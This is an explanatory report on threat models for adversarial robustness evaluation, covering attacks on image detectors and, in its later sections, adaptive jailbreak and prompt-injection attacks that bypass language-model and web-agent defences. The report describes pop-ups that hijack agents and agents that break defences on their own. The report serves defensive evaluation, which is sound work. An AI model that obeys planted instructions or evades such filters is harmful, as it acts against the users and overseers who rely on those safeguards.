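# Threat models for adversarial robustness evaluation: knowledgeable and oblivious attackers

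## What does a threat model specify?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep giving right answers while someone tries to make it give wrong ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces such attacks to a 1988 work by the computer scientists Kearns and Li. In 2004, researchers showed that altered messages could get past simple spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks with small, calculated changes to the input. An input altered like this is called an adversarial example, and researchers have since made them for malware scanners, face recognition, speech recognition and chatbots. A robustness evaluation measures how well a system resists such attacks, and the result is usually a percentage.

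Suppose the operator of a card-fraud detector reports that it stops 99% of attacks. The operator might have replayed last year's frauds by people who had never heard of this detector. Or they might have taken known frauds and varied the amounts at random, or given a team of specialists the detector's code and a month to beat it. A bank should expect very different losses depending on which test produced the 99%.

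A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted changes and effort, and a claim of robustness holds only relative to that model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a robustness claim without a threat model is often unfalsifiable or trivially false. For instance, an attacker with no limits could flip bits in the model's weights, and no defence against altered inputs would help.

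The attacks considered here are evasion attacks, which happen at test time: the attacker alters only the input that an already trained model has to classify. Poisoning attacks corrupt the data from which the model learns. This distinction needs care with tabular foundation models, which are pretrained models for rows of data that take labelled example rows as context when they make a prediction. An attacker can tamper with the context or with the row being classified, and *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats these as separate capabilities when it compares attacks on network intrusion detectors.

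### The four parts, for a card fraudster

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a threat model for card fraud that differs from the usual one for images in almost every respect.

The fraudster wants a fraudulent payment to pass as genuine, and gains nothing when a genuine payment is flagged as fraud. Attacks on image classifiers usually also require that a person not notice the change. Lunghi and colleagues drop this condition because human investigators look at only the few most suspicious transactions, and the fraudster only has to avoid being among them.

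The threat model assumes that the fraudster may know how the system works, including how it computes its features, but does not have the trained classifier's weights, which change over time. The fraudster also lacks the card's payment history, which matters because the detector scores each payment partly on features aggregated from past transactions on the same card or at the same terminal.

The perturbation set contains all the changes a threat model allows, which depend on what the attacker controls. Lunghi and colleagues write a transaction as $x = \langle x_c, x_k, x_u \rangle$. The fraudster controls the features in $x_c$, such as the amount, knows but cannot alter those in $x_k$, such as the card number, and neither knows nor directly sets those in $x_u$, such as the transaction history. For images, the perturbation set often limits the change in each pixel to at most $\epsilon$. *Feature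 Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2020) instead lets the attacker change up to $b$ features of a data row by any amount. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) combines a distance budget with the task's own constraints, so that the altered row is still a possible row. For malware, the size of the change hardly matters, and the attacker may rewrite the program freely as long as it still does its harm.

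The last entry is the attacker's effort. A fraudster has a limited number of cards, the bank may block any of them, and every probe of the detector is an attempted fraud. Lunghi and colleagues model this as a fixed number of rounds in which the attacker has to balance learning about the detector against exploiting what has already worked. Carlini and colleagues list only goals, knowledge and capabilities, and many papers leave effort implicit. Effort deserves its own entry because an attack that needs ten thousand trial payments is no threat to this bank, whatever its success rate in the laboratory.

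### Two kinds of failure, and how to count them

Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an input, $y$ its correct label and $S$ the perturbation set. The system fails in the worst case at $x$ if

$$\text{there exists } d \in S \text{ such that } f(x+d) \neq y.$$

The average-case question needs one more ingredient, a probability distribution $D$ over the changes. The failure rate at $x$ is then

$$p(x) = \Pr_{d \sim D}\left[f(x+d) \neq y\right].$$

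(The plus sign is shorthand. For a payment it may mean a different amount, for a text a different word.)

Suppose a fraud has 1,000 permitted variations and the detector misses 10 of them. If every variation is equally likely, the average-case failure rate is 1%, and the operator can truthfully report a 99% detection rate. In the worst case, the detector fails on this fraud, because a fraudster who can find one of the ten will use it. Whether the fraudster can find one depends on knowledge and effort. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a requirement between the two, that a system withstand most perturbations rather than all of them. In the notation above, $p(x)$ must stay below a small tolerance. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares this to control theory, where engineers also settle for guarantees that hold with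 high probability.

Both formulas concern a single input. To score a whole system, evaluators average over many inputs, and the result can be confusing because "worst case" then describes only the choice of change. Carlini and colleagues write the expected worst-case loss as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d \in S} L\big(f(x+d), y\big)\right],$$

where $L$ is a loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The maximum sits inside the average, so the attacker picks a fresh change for each input, but nobody picks the inputs to suit the attacker.

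Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the system still classifies correctly after the attack. The attack should be the best one in $S$, but evaluators run the attacks they have, which may miss a change that works. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. When evaluators run several attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an input as misclassified if any of them succeeds on it.

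The attack success rate is sometimes 100% minus robust accuracy, but papers differ on whether to count inputs that the system got wrong before the attack. For example, a classifier might be right on 90% of inputs, and an attack might flip 20% of those. Counting only the inputs that were originally classified correctly, the attack success rate is 20%, but robust accuracy over all inputs is 72%, not 80%.

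The denominator causes more serious trouble when the attacker gets several tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a chatbot to comply with requests it should refuse. On a Llama 2 model, Generation Exploitation scored 89% and Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) scored 31%. For Generation Exploitation, a request counted as a success if at least one of 392 sampled answers complied, while GCG had only one answer per request. A request that succeeds on 1% of tries will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model without a jailbreak, 50 times each with highly random sampling, and got at least one compliant answer for 83% of them. An earlier study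 had reported 31% for single tries at the same requests, though with a different judge.

If a bank's fraud detector stops 99% of individual attempts, and attempts are independent, it will stop every attempt by only about 37% of fraudsters who make 100 attempts each. So "stops 99% of attacks" is ambiguous even when everyone agrees on what an attack is, because the rate could be per attempt or per fraudster.

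The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. This is easy for a payment, which either goes through or doesn't. For chatbots, a second model often judges success, and its errors may differ from system to system. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, exactly half of the attacks succeed against each of two chatbots, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The expected measured success rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge more often misses successful attacks on the first chatbot and more often counts failed attacks as successes on the second.

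### White, grey and black boxes

Most papers describe the attacker's knowledge as white-box, black-box or grey-box. In the NIST taxonomy, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training). This category also includes attackers who know about the defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, except perhaps its answers to queries. A grey-box attacker falls between the two and may know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data.

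An attacker who knows the model's parameters can calculate how to change an input to raise the loss. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard procedure, projected gradient descent. The attacker computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each input feature, then takes a step in the direction that raises it most. If the step leaves the perturbation set, the attacker moves the input back to the set's edge. The attacker repeats this process, perhaps a thousand times. Without the parameters, an attacker has to estimate these directions from queries or take them from another model.

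Papers use the labels white-box, grey-box and black-box inconsistently, so comparing results across papers requires checking how each one describes its attacker. For example, an attacker may know every parameter of an image classifier but not know that a separate detector screens its inputs. *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (2021) calls this the black-box setting, *DAFAR* (2021) calls it grey-box, and *RAID* (2020) calls the attacker a "static" kind of white-box attacker. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) treats an attacker unaware of the detector as the weakest of its three adversaries. Lunghi and colleagues classify their fraudster's attacks as black-box, though a fraudster who understands the feature engineering would be grey-box by NIST's definition.

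Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) give a finer classification in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers. They sort what an attacker may know into information about the model, the data, the training procedure and the defence, and then identify which items include others. An attacker with the model's parameters can compute its scores for any input, and one with the scores can read off the predicted label, so these three items can be ranked. But an attacker who has the training data and one who has the architecture each know something the other doesn't, so they can't be ranked on a scale from black-box to white-box.

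One convention about what the attacker knows comes from cryptography. *La cryptographie militaire* (Kerckhoffs, 1883) required that a cipher system need no secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without compromising security. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) restates this in modern terms as the rule that security must rest only on the choice of keys, with everything else treated as public. Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning by assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, but they let the defender keep a small secret that is easy to replace and that queries cannot reveal.

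### What "oblivious" means

An attacker who does not meet Kerckhoffs's assumption is often called oblivious, but the word has several meanings. Unless stated otherwise, this report uses it for an attacker who does not know, or does not use, facts about the defence.

The attacker may also not know the model itself. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) rightly tests "unknown target model" and "unknown defense" as separate conditions, since an attacker can know the model or the defense without knowing the other.

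A threat model may also specify what the attacker knows about the training data. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) compares a poisoner who has seen the training examples with one who knows only the distribution they came from. For the Lasso, a regression method that also selects features, it proves that the two attackers differ significantly in power under certain conditions on the data. In some of its experiments, an attacker who knew 20% of the data did little better than one who knew none of it.

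In the theory of algorithms, an oblivious adversary is one who cannot see the algorithm's random choices. The usual setting is a streaming algorithm, which reads a long sequence of items one at a time, keeps only a small summary and usually makes random choices as it runs. *Separating Adaptive Streaming from Oblivious Streaming* (2021) calls the setting oblivious when the sequence does not depend on those choices. The adversary may still know the algorithm's code. According to *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (2020), the standard analysis allows even the worst possible sequence, as long as it is fixed before the algorithm makes any random choices. An adaptive adversary watches the outputs and uses them to pick each new item. Handling an adaptive adversary can take far more memory. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) describes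 a problem that takes memory of order $\log^2 w$ in the oblivious setting and at least $w$ in the adversarial one. When $w$ is a million, $\log^2 w$ is about 400.

The gap does not appear in every field. In statistics, an oblivious adversary corrupts the distribution before anyone draws a sample, while an adaptive one sees the sample and then alters part of it. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that these two adversaries are equivalent. So a result about "oblivious adversaries" in one field does not automatically apply in another just because both use the term.

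### Knowledge, feedback and computing effort

An oblivious attacker can still be strong. Knowledge, feedback from the target and computing effort are separate, so an attacker can lack one and have plenty of the others. The static attacker in *RAID* has all of the network's parameters, can run any white-box attack on it, and is unaware only of the detector. The attacker in *Defense That Attacks* (2025) has neither the target's parameters nor any feedback, since the rules allow zero queries. That attacker still has complete access to a surrogate model, can run projected gradient descent on it for as long as the budget allows, and then relies on transfer, meaning that the finished example also fools the target.

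Attackers differ in how much feedback they get from the model. NIST distinguishes attacks that use the model's confidence scores from attacks that use only its final decision, and reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A thousand queries is few for a public web service, but many if each one uses up a stolen payment card.

The attacker's computing power is a separate assumption from its access to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study of defences for language models, defines three levels of access, from full parameters down to generated text only. Nasr and colleagues grant the attacker large computing resources at every level because they want to know whether a defence works, rather than how much computation it takes to break. GCG, for example, uses about 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to tune a suffix of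 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). *Robust Algorithms on Adaptive Inputs from Bounded Adversaries* (2023), a theoretical paper, likewise treats limits on computing time and limits on interaction with the algorithm as two separate ways to bound an adversary.

Real attackers may have little of any of these. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring the images, without running any optimisation.

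## What does knowing the defence let an attacker do?

The phishing attackers did not use optimisation. Attackers who do must choose an objective, and knowing the defence can change which one they choose.

Some defences put an image classifier $F$ behind a detector $D$, a second model that rejects inputs it classifies as adversarial. (In this section, $D$ no longer stands for a distribution of changes.) To beat the system, the attacker needs an altered image $x'$ that $F$ misclassifies and $D$ accepts.

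An oblivious attacker works against $F$ alone. In the attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), the attacker picks a wrong class $t$ and solves

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|^2 + c\,\ell_F(x').$$

The first term keeps the altered image close to the original. The second is a loss that falls as $F$ moves towards class $t$:

$$\ell_F(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_F(x')_i - Z_F(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

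Here $Z_F(x')_i$ is the classifier's raw score for class $i$. The loss stops falling once the score for class $t$ exceeds every other class's score by $\kappa$, so a larger $\kappa$ produces a more confident mistake. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms, and the attacker finds a good value by binary search.

A knowledgeable attacker adds a term for the detector:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|^2 + c\,\big(\ell_F(x') + \ell_D(x')\big),$$

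where $\ell_D$ is zero if $D$ accepts $x'$ and positive otherwise. This is a joint objective, because the same image has to fool $F$ and pass $D$.

The joint problem is never easier than the original one, since every image that solves it also fools $F$. An oblivious attack doesn't measure how much harder the joint problem is. The attacker stops at some image that fools $F$, and $D$ may reject it, but other images nearby may fool $F$ and pass $D$. If $D$ catches 98% of oblivious attacks, then 98% of the time one particular algorithm stopped at an image that $D$ rejects.

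Detection rates like this are easy to get because attack algorithms leave recognizable traits in the images they produce. As Tramèr and colleagues explain, an algorithm that searches for the smallest change stops just across the boundary between two classes. Projected gradient descent keeps going, which makes the classifier abnormally confident in the wrong answer. A detector can use either trait, but an image doesn't need either one to fool $F$, so an attacker who knows what $D$ detects can avoid it.

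### Ten detectors, three attackers

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers on two standard sets of small images. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of things like trucks and aeroplanes.

Attackers can be grouped into three types by how much they know about the detector. The zero-knowledge adversary is oblivious to it. The perfect-knowledge adversary has its parameters. The limited-knowledge adversary knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute detector and relies on attacks that fool the substitute also fooling the real one.

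Two of the detectors learned from examples of attacks. One gave the classifier an eleventh class for adversarial images, and the other was a separate network that distinguished natural images from adversarial ones. On MNIST, they caught 98.5% and 98% of oblivious attacks.

To attack the eleven-class network, Carlini and Wagner simply ran their usual attack on it, with one of the ten digits as the target. For the separate detector, they combined the two networks into a single function $G$ with eleven outputs. The first ten are the classifier's own scores, and the last is

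$$G(x)_{11} = \big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j,$$

where $Z_D(x)$ is positive if the detector classifies $x$ as adversarial. Suppose the highest of the ten class scores is 8. If $Z_D$ is 0.5, the eleventh output is 12 and wins. If $Z_D$ is −0.5, the eleventh output is 4 and loses. So an attacker who gets $G$ to output a wrong digit has fooled the classifier and passed the detector at once.

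Both attacks succeeded every time, but they had no upper limit on the size of the change, and without one an attacker could turn any digit into any other. Because the attack looks for the smallest change that works, the distortion is more informative than the success rate. This distortion, the average Euclidean distance between the original and the altered image, was 2.05 for the undefended classifier, and 2.26 and 2.31 for the defended ones. The attacker could therefore escape a detector with a 98% detection rate by making changes 10 to 13% larger.

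The results for some of the other detectors were more mixed:

| Detector | Oblivious attacks stopped | Extra distortion needed with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Eleventh class (MNIST) | 98.5% | 10% |
| Separate network (MNIST) | 98% | 13% |
| Network reading the classifier's inner layers (CIFAR-10) | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 34% |
| Blurring the image first (MNIST) | 80% | none |
| Checking whether answers vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off (MNIST) | 75% | 80% |

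The last of these, the dropout detector, held up best. On CIFAR-10, it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, though people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

One detector used principal component analysis, which re-describes an image as a sum of patterns ordered by how much they vary across the data. It worked on MNIST because adversarial digits made unusually heavy use of the patterns that vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced this to a peculiarity of MNIST, whose border pixels are nearly always exactly zero. Nothing in the attack algorithm kept those pixels at zero, so it changed them slightly. An attacker who knows this can leave the border unchanged. The detector found no difference between natural and adversarial images on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have no such blank border.

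Five of the ten detectors added no robustness against an attacker with full knowledge, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. Even against an oblivious attacker, six were much less effective than their designers believed, often because the designers had tested them on weak attacks. The inner-layer detector, for example, caught 99% of simple attacks but did worse against the stronger attack in the table.

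Carlini and Wagner ran their tests in an order that saves work, starting with a strong oblivious attack. If the detector fails this test, no further tests are needed, because attackers who know more can run the same attack. If it passes, the evaluator must then try an attack with full knowledge. A detector that withstands that attack will also withstand one with limited knowledge, so the limited-knowledge test is informative only when the oblivious attack fails and the full-knowledge attack succeeds. It then shows whether keeping the detector's parameters secret would help. Secrecy would not have helped much for the eleven-class network, because an attacker who trained a substitute on different data succeeded 98% of the time.

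This logic assumes that the evaluator has found the best attack at each level of knowledge. But an attack that uses full knowledge of the defence can fail because the evaluator built it badly.

### Obfuscated gradients

This problem was common in the next set of defences that researchers examined. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studied nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. The defences' designers had argued, without a mathematical proof, that they were robust even to attackers with full access.

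Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. These defences left adversarial examples in place but made the gradient, the direction that iterative attacks follow, useless for finding them. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

Their methods show a second use for knowledge of the defence. Besides adding the right terms to the objective, the attacker can work around whatever is blocking the search:

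- Some defences include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. The attacker runs the defence as it is, but substitutes a similar smooth function when calculating the gradient. If the step is meant to clean up an image and return nearly the same one, the attacker can often just pretend that it does nothing.
- Some defences are random, so a single gradient reflects a single roll of the dice. The attacker averages the gradient over many rolls.
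- Some defences run a long loop of calculations, which makes the gradient shrink to nothing or blow up. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of a different variable and avoids differentiating through the loop.

For example, one defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had tried attacks on a few fixed random patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and thought a broader attack would be computationally impossible. An attack that averaged over the random choices reduced accuracy to 0%.

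Another defence, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 became 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples made against it, the encoding seemed to give 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. An attack by Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30%. Adversarial training alone gives about 50%, so the encoding had made the model less robust.

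The original evaluation of thermometer encoding contained a clue. Adversarial images made for a different model had reduced accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack with full access had only reduced it to 80%. This should never happen, because an attacker with full access can always ignore it and use the other model's images. When an attack with more knowledge does worse, the evaluator has measured a flaw in the attack. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs:

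- A single step works better than many.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient misses.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- An unlimited budget doesn't raise it to 100%.

A detector can withstand an adaptive attack and still fail against an oblivious one. This happened with a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a statistic calculated from an input's distances to its nearest neighbours. Its designers did not intend it as a defence, but they tested it with an adaptive attack that penalised suspicious LID values, which succeeded 0% of the time. Athalye and colleagues then tried an attack that was oblivious to the detector and aimed only for high-confidence mistakes. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the altered images as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered ones. The designers' attack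 had failed because an image's nearest neighbours change as the attack alters the image, so the gradient pointed in the wrong direction.

Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the claimed robustness of two of the nine defences. Both used adversarial training and did not obfuscate gradients, and one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Knowing how adversarial training works gives an attacker little advantage, because the designers had already trained and tested the model against a strong attack on the whole system.

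### An adaptive attack can have the wrong objective

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after a defence is complete, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model. If the designer then changes the defence, the evaluator needs a new adaptive attack. In the surveys that Tramèr and colleagues cite, the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

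Tramèr and colleagues then examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, reducing accuracy well below the published figures, though not always to zero. They needed no new techniques. In many cases, the designers had reused an adaptive attack that broke some earlier defence, without working out what attack the new defence required.

The objective itself was often wrong. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. (Their attacker maximises the loss, whereas the formulas above are minimised.) With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimiser can produce an image that fails as an attack.

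One of the thirteen defences had a separate detector for each class and accepted an image only if the detector for the predicted class accepted it. The designers' adaptive attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among all the wrong-class detectors. If the classifier predicted "dog" and the attack raised the cat detector's score, the loss improved but the system still rejected the image. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class, pushed the classifier to predict it, and then raised the score of that class's detector. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. Robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%, at a setting where the detector wrongly rejected 5% of normal images.

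In another case, the designers tested their detector with an attack that addressed only half of what it measured. The detector added random noise to an image and checked how far the classifier's scores moved. It could catch an adversarial image either because noise changed the predicted class, or because the classifier was far too confident at first and noise lowered its scores. The designers' attack made images that withstood noise but left the classifier's confidence abnormally high. They reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues made each altered image match the scores of an ordinary image from a different class, so that the confidence looked normal too. This alone reduced detection to 17% for the basic version of the detector. When they also averaged over the noise, detection fell to 0%.

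Carlini and Wagner had run into a similar problem in 2017. They first attacked the dropout detector with the combined function $G$ that had worked well elsewhere, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. The uncertainty score came from the network's probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no value of $c$ could balance the terms. They then dropped $G$ and searched for an image that would fool many randomly thinned copies of the network at once. If all the copies give the same wrong answer, the detector finds no disagreement. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they could have truthfully reported that the detector resisted an adaptive attack with full knowledge.

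A more complicated objective is not necessarily better. For a detector with two checks, the designers wrote an attack that combined four losses. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one loss would dominate the others. They also noticed that two versions of projected gradient descent, which normally perform within a few percentage points of each other, had success rates of 8.5% and 32%. The cause was a missing step in the code that normalises the gradient. Their own, much simpler attack made a high-confidence adversarial image and searched along the line between it and the original for a point that passed both checks. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the adversarial images.

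Evaluators will find it hard to know when to stop looking for a better attack. Tramèr and colleagues thought that the true accuracy under attack of the classifier with class detectors was close to 11%, partly because the defence was simple and partly because more steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point. They acknowledge that this evidence is empirical and not a proof. They also warn against treating their attacks as a template, because for any attack someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it.

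### Automating the attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people would always have to design adaptive attacks by hand. AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks, had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and it only partly broke two that they broke completely. Evaluators also can't apply it directly to systems that detect and reject inputs.

However, Nasr and colleagues observe that simple algorithms such as projected gradient descent break image defences far more effectively than any human could (this does not hold for language models). These views are compatible, because in all the cases above a person worked out what the algorithm should search for.

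AI agents have started to take over that part too. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can break image defences on its own. The agent gets the defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change them, and has to produce adversarial versions. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its normal level, so a drop from 90% to 40% would count even though the defence hasn't failed completely.

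The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from real research code, plus 24 from a self-study course that had been rewritten to be easy to analyse. The agent works in four stages, much as a human expert would. It gets the defence running, makes it differentiable, tries a single gradient step, and then extends this to a full iterative attack. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in the March 2025 version, the agent completed the first stage on 31 of the 51 real defences, the second on 22, the third on 13 and the last on 11.

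Some of these failures have little to do with robustness. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the software library TensorFlow, mostly because they kept calling functions the old version doesn't have. Other failures are more familiar ones, such as the agent often getting stuck on steps with no simple differentiable version and never finding the right fix when a defence had obfuscated gradients.

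In the version of the paper from the ICML conference in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, up from 21% for the best model in March. An ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the course versions. Published attacks had already broken some of the defences, and the models might have seen those attacks in training, though giving an earlier agent the relevant attack paper did not help it much.

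In the March tests, an attempt cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so where agents succeed, an adaptive attack no longer takes days of an expert's time. The tests used 2025 models, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents working without human help invented white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods of attacking language models.

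## How far do fixed tests overstate the defences of language models and agents?

Attacks on language models consist of ordinary text. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page. Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents, which are language models that can use tools, because a planted instruction can make an agent delete a file or send it to a stranger.

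Designers usually test their defences by running a published list of attack prompts against the defended model and counting how many succeed. These prompts were written to work on an earlier model, and nobody revises them when the defence blocks them.

### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks tuned to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. The attacks came from four families, all of which use a loop in which the attacker proposes text, scores the results, keeps the best candidates and uses them to write new ones.

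- **Gradient attacks** use the model's parameters to decide which words to swap. Nasr and colleagues consider them unreliable for text and used one on a single defence.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains a language model to attack. The attacking model gets the methods section of the defence's paper, writes a prompt, sees the response and a score, and tries again, five times per session.
- **Search** keeps a pool of prompts and has Gemini-2.5 Pro rewrite the promising ones. Another model scores each attempt from 1 to 10, and the attacker can make up to 800 queries per scenario.
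- **People** write prompts by hand.

Three of the defences work by prompting. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a protective prompt optimised against known jailbreaks. A reinforcement-learning attack bypassed RPO 98% of the time.

Three more defences train the model on examples of attacks. The designers of one of these, MetaSecAlign, had reported a 2% attack success rate on a fixed test, but using search to find attacks raised it to 96%. The other two defences, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, failed every time.

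Four defences are filters, separate models that block suspicious text. With Gemini-2.5 Pro as the agent's model, search beat three of them at least 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

The last two defences depend on a secret. Data Sentinel, for example, asks a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text it is checking. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably hijacked it. The attacks on Data Sentinel all failed at first. Midway through training, the attacking model found a few prompts that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that exploited details of the defence's mechanism.

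Nasr and colleagues ran the search attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated email, calendars, chat and travel bookings. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, they report success rates as low as 1% with the benchmark's fixed attack and above 95% with search. But these rates depend heavily on the model behind the defence. The 1% is for Spotlighting on top of MetaSecAlign, which let through only 5% of fixed attacks on its own. With two ordinary models, the results were:

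| Defence | Gemini-2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini-2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
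| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

A fixed test can overstate both how safe the whole system is and how much of that safety comes from the defence. On Gemini-2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, the fixed attack overstated the system's safety, since search raised the attack success rate from 28% to 99%. It did not overstate Spotlighting's contribution. Spotlighting lowered the success rate by two points in the fixed test and by one point under search, so either test was enough to show that it does almost nothing for this model.

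PIGuard's contribution did shrink. In the fixed test it stopped everything that had got through before, but under search it stopped only 29% of attacks. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

The fixed test cannot compare defences on GPT-5 Mini, because the attack already fails on the undefended model. A defence that did nothing would still have a 0% attack success rate on this test.

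Fixed tests can also make a weak defence look strong. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter on a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On a fixed list of harmful requests, the filter cut the attack success rate from 26% to 3%. They also ran two automated adaptive jailbreaks, which rewrite their prompts using only the system's responses. The filter cut the success rate of one from 50% to 40%, and the other succeeded 98% of the time with or without the filter.

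Attack success also depends on the base model. The jailbreak that succeeded 98% of the time on undefended DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 30% of the time on GLM-5.2 and 19% on Kimi K3.

### The contest

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. In each of the 40 challenges, an agent worked on a task while the contestant tried to make it take a specific harmful action. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, and then learned whether they had succeeded. They did not know whether a defence was running.

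The human attackers beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that the search attack also tried, at least one person succeeded each time, while search succeeded on 69%. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than search. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the algorithm, which ran once per scenario while many people worked on each one. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have helped it a lot.

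The contestants were therefore oblivious attackers, but they had feedback, time and a reason to keep trying.

### Pop-ups that hijack web agents

The AgentDojo attacks are text, but many agents also look at screenshots of web pages. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdaptiveVPI, a benchmark for attacks on these agents. The attacker, who might control an advertising slot, shows the agent a harmless-looking pop-up, such as a notice that the session has expired. The pop-up's button leads to a fake sign-in page, a page asking for permissions, or a file download. The destination appears in the page's code but not in the screenshot.

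The benchmark tests computer-use agents, which see only a screenshot and choose where to click, and browser-use agents, which also get a list of the page's buttons and fields. Each type faces 180 pages, which combine ten websites, six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes. An agent counts as compromised if it types into a sign-in form, grants a permission or requests a file before the defence raises an alarm.

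The static attacker knows nothing about the defence and uses the pages as they are. The adaptive attacker has a description of how the defence works, including its prompts and decision rules, but not its weights. A language model rewrites the pop-up's title, text and button label, chooses among a few backgrounds, and sees how the defence reacted. The adaptive attacker gets at most ten rounds per page. Zhang and colleagues then run the selected page three more times, giving 540 runs per defence and agent type.

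Some of the compromise rates were:

| Defence | Browser-use, static | Browser-use, adaptive | Computer-use, static | Computer-use, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | not run | 92.0% | not run |
| SnapGuard (checks the screenshot) | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
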